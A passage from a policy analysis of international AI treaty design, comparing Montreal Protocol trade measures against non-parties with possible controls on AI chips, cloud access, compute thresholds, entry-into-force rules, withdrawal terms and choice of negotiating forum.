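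A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "human control". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the paper's draft treaty would prohibit training any model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, regardless of its capabilities.

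Numerical limits go out of date, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued, after three years developers could stay under the limit and still train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore lets a technical body revise the limit and also restricts research into more efficient methods.

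### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

A holdout may gain from other countries' restraint. If members of a treaty stop making a chemical, factories outside can take over their customers. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with non-parties. The rules appear in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), and the OECD described how members applied them:

- Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
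- They drew up a list of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and were to ban imports of those from non-parties too. They dropped plans for similar lists for other chemicals, partly because the main producers had joined by then.
- They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics cleaned with CFCs carried no detectable trace, and in 1993 the parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible.
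- They agreed to discourage exports of production technology to non-parties and to stop giving new subsidies or credit for them. Technology for recycling or for substitutes was exempt.

The treaty also gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its official consumption rose from 80 to 100. It then had to cut its own use or persuade the customer to join.

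Two details made the system harder to evade. A non-party that met the limits and reported its data could trade like a member, so the penalty depended more on a state's conduct than on whether it had joined. A party that rejected a later amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covered, so a state could not join for the trade benefits and then choose which limits to accept.

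The pressure on a holdout grows as other states join. Suppose staying outside is worth 3 points to a state, and it loses half a point for each member that stops trading with it. With four members it stays out, but with more than six it is better off joining. The first members have the hardest task because their trade restrictions may hurt them without changing any other state's decision.

Brack, in a 1996 report on trade and the ozone treaty, concluded that the treaty's trade rules contributed significantly to attracting members. It is hard to say how much, because developing countries that joined also got money and an extra ten years to comply. The American manufacturer DuPont had also announced in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The trade restrictions did not end smuggling. The environmental campaign group EIA (2025)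 reports that illegal trade in refrigerants continues and that only 29 parties issue a separate licence for each shipment.

Other treaties have copied the idea in different forms. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, compares the ozone rules with those on endangered species and hazardous waste. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) recommended similar measures for a plastics treaty. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste lets members trade with a non-party under a separate agreement that is no less environmentally sound. The United States never joined Basel but trades waste destined for recycling with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement. Such an exception can keep standards up, but it also gives a holdout with access to another forum less reason to join.

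Trade measures have to be credible as well as painful. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a threat that worked. The United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, lost the case at the WTO, and removed the tariffs in late 2003, shortly before the EU was due to retaliate against products such as Florida citrus fruit. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would be as credible or legitimate in a general climate treaty, and instead proposes separate but linked agreements on individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. This argument for some fragmentation also applies to red lines, because a measure that could restrain a large AI developer may have no effect on a police force.

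### Chips, cloud access and markets

An AI red line could use several kinds of restriction on outsiders, but different states control them.

| What members could withhold | Who controls it | Which holdouts it could influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Mainly the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | States without a chip industry | China is developing its own supply |
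| Cloud access (renting distant computers) | Mostly American companies, and some Chinese ones | States that rent instead of building | Customers can change provider |
| Access to customers | The EU, the US, China and other large markets | States whose companies need foreign sales | Use of a banned system may leave no trace in the product |

The chip restrictions most closely resemble the ozone treaty. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia designed most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone made one essential machine, and two or three companies dominated the supply of memory.

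Their draft treaty would admit states to a coalition led by the United States and China. Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They could usually sell chips to each other, but selling the equipment would require unanimous approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The equipment rule is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state that had left the treaty.

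Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres. The commentary on the draft suggests that members could later end these rentals or cut off non-members' online access to AI models.

A little smuggling matters less for chips than for CFCs, because every smuggled cylinder of CFCs does some damage. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. But if efficiency kept improving at the rate they cite, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks.

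Restrictions on chips would also do little against surveillance systems, autonomous drones or models whose weights are already public. A customs officer cannot tell whether a banned AI system helped design a drug or write a piece of software, so market restrictions face the same problem that the ozone treaty's members could not solve in 1993.

The greatest difficulty is that the states most likely to refuse a limit control much of what members would need to withhold. If the United States and China both support a limit, they can make refusal very damaging for other states. If the United States refuses, a coalition of other states would have to rely mainly on its own markets and on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, and could expect American retaliation. Withholding chips can also lead to a legal dispute. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American chip controls, which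 the United States defends on national security grounds.

The draft goes beyond trade measures. If there were credible evidence that any state was developing superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. The draft presents this as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments would reject that reading, since the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a treaty cannot remove the legal protection of a state that never joined it. Non-members would have a strong reason to challenge the coalition in the General Assembly, where they could vote.

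### Terms for joining and leaving

A treaty's entry-into-force rule sets how many states must ratify it before it binds anyone. A low threshold lets the treaty take effect quickly. Raising it reassures states that they will not be restrained alone, but also gives reluctant governments bargaining power.

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications to enter into force, from parties that accounted for at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the substances it controlled. It entered into force on schedule in January 1989.

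The Kyoto Protocol shows the danger of this approach. It needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had about 36 per cent, refused to ratify. The remaining countries had 64 per cent with Russia but only 47 without it, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. Barrett notes that Canada and Japan also demanded generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks in return for ratifying. The danger is even clearer in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it.

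A high threshold could in theory discourage free-riding, because a state would know that nothing will happen unless it joins. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, considers this threat rarely credible, since the other states usually have reasons to act anyway. For AI, a threshold based on computing power would probably give the United States a veto. That may be acceptable for a limit on self-improving systems, since such a limit would achieve little without the United States, but it would be a mistake for a ban on mass surveillance, where each state's restraint protects its own population.

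Exit terms affect who joins a treaty. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved and the limits could end. Finke's 2026 proposal tries to provide such terms for a cap on AI training. A new organisation would spend five years working out what would make relaxing the cap safe, including preparations for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would then have to agree to its conditions.

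| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years | Unlimited |
| If governments disagree about relaxing the limits | They can extend the agreement by two years or end it | The limits continue |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months, after extraordinary events | Twelve months, after extraordinary events |
| What a departing state must give up | Nothing specified | Large clusters of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |

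Finke's terms would be much easier for a leading state to accept, but they also give opponents of the limits a reason to reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay in place unless the United States and China agree to loosen them, so delay helps the side that wants to keep them.

The longer notice period may help less than it appears to. A state that leaves in order to build a forbidden system is unlikely to hand over its chips first, and if that state were the United States, only China could put serious pressure on it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make withdrawal damaging even for a great power, but also make it more reluctant to join. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside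 the agreement could realistically catch up. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties consent.

### One forum or several?

Campaigners cannot write most of these terms themselves, but they can choose whether to concentrate on one forum or take the same text to several at once.

Negotiating in a single forum helps small delegations. The seven countries that proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons asked for 25 days of negotiations in a year. If each day of meetings needs a day of preparation, four such processes would take 200 working days, almost a full year for one diplomat. Many small missions have one person covering all technology issues, so a campaign that runs in four forums may lose the votes it most needs. With a single forum, supporters can also tell when a government has broken its word, because the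 government cannot promise to support a ban somewhere else.

Campaigns can benefit from working in several forums. If one forum fails, a campaign that is already active in another loses less time. A justice ministry might also accept wording at the Council of Europe that the defence ministry would have resisted in weapons talks.

It is harder to keep a text the same across forums than to propose the same text in each. Suppose the text has ten provisions, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving negotiations in a given forum. The whole text then has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving in one forum, and only a 4 per cent chance of surviving in all three. The likely result is three versions of the ban, from which opponents can choose. Campaigners would do better to protect a short core, the definition and the prohibition, and let the forums differ on the rest.

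A weak text in one forum can also keep other forums from adopting stronger ones. Diplomats often reuse language they have already agreed on, and a government that has accepted a voluntary guideline can say that the matter is settled. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban feared this when they rejected a weaker protocol in 2011.

But weak texts have also been starting points for stronger rules. The Cartagena Protocol's preamble reaffirms the precautionary approach of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which was not binding. The ozone treaties began in March 1985 with a convention that contained no controls, because governments could not agree on any, but did include a procedure for adding protocols. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, and governments used that procedure to adopt binding cuts in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. A weak AI text is less likely to become a ceiling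 if it includes a date and a procedure for strengthening it, and if it expressly allows stricter rules elsewhere, as the Montreal Protocol does.

For most red lines, it is probably best to negotiate in one forum and then seek endorsements in others. A ban could spread from there the way the OECD's AI principles spread to the G20, with little burden on small delegations. The first forum should be the one likely to produce the strictest text that still covers the states whose participation matters.

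This approach would not work for limits on self-improving systems if the United States and China insist on deciding them between themselves. Parallel resolutions in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council would then be more useful to campaigners. If both resolutions contained the same definition of a self-improving system, the two countries would find it harder to justify a looser definition of their own.
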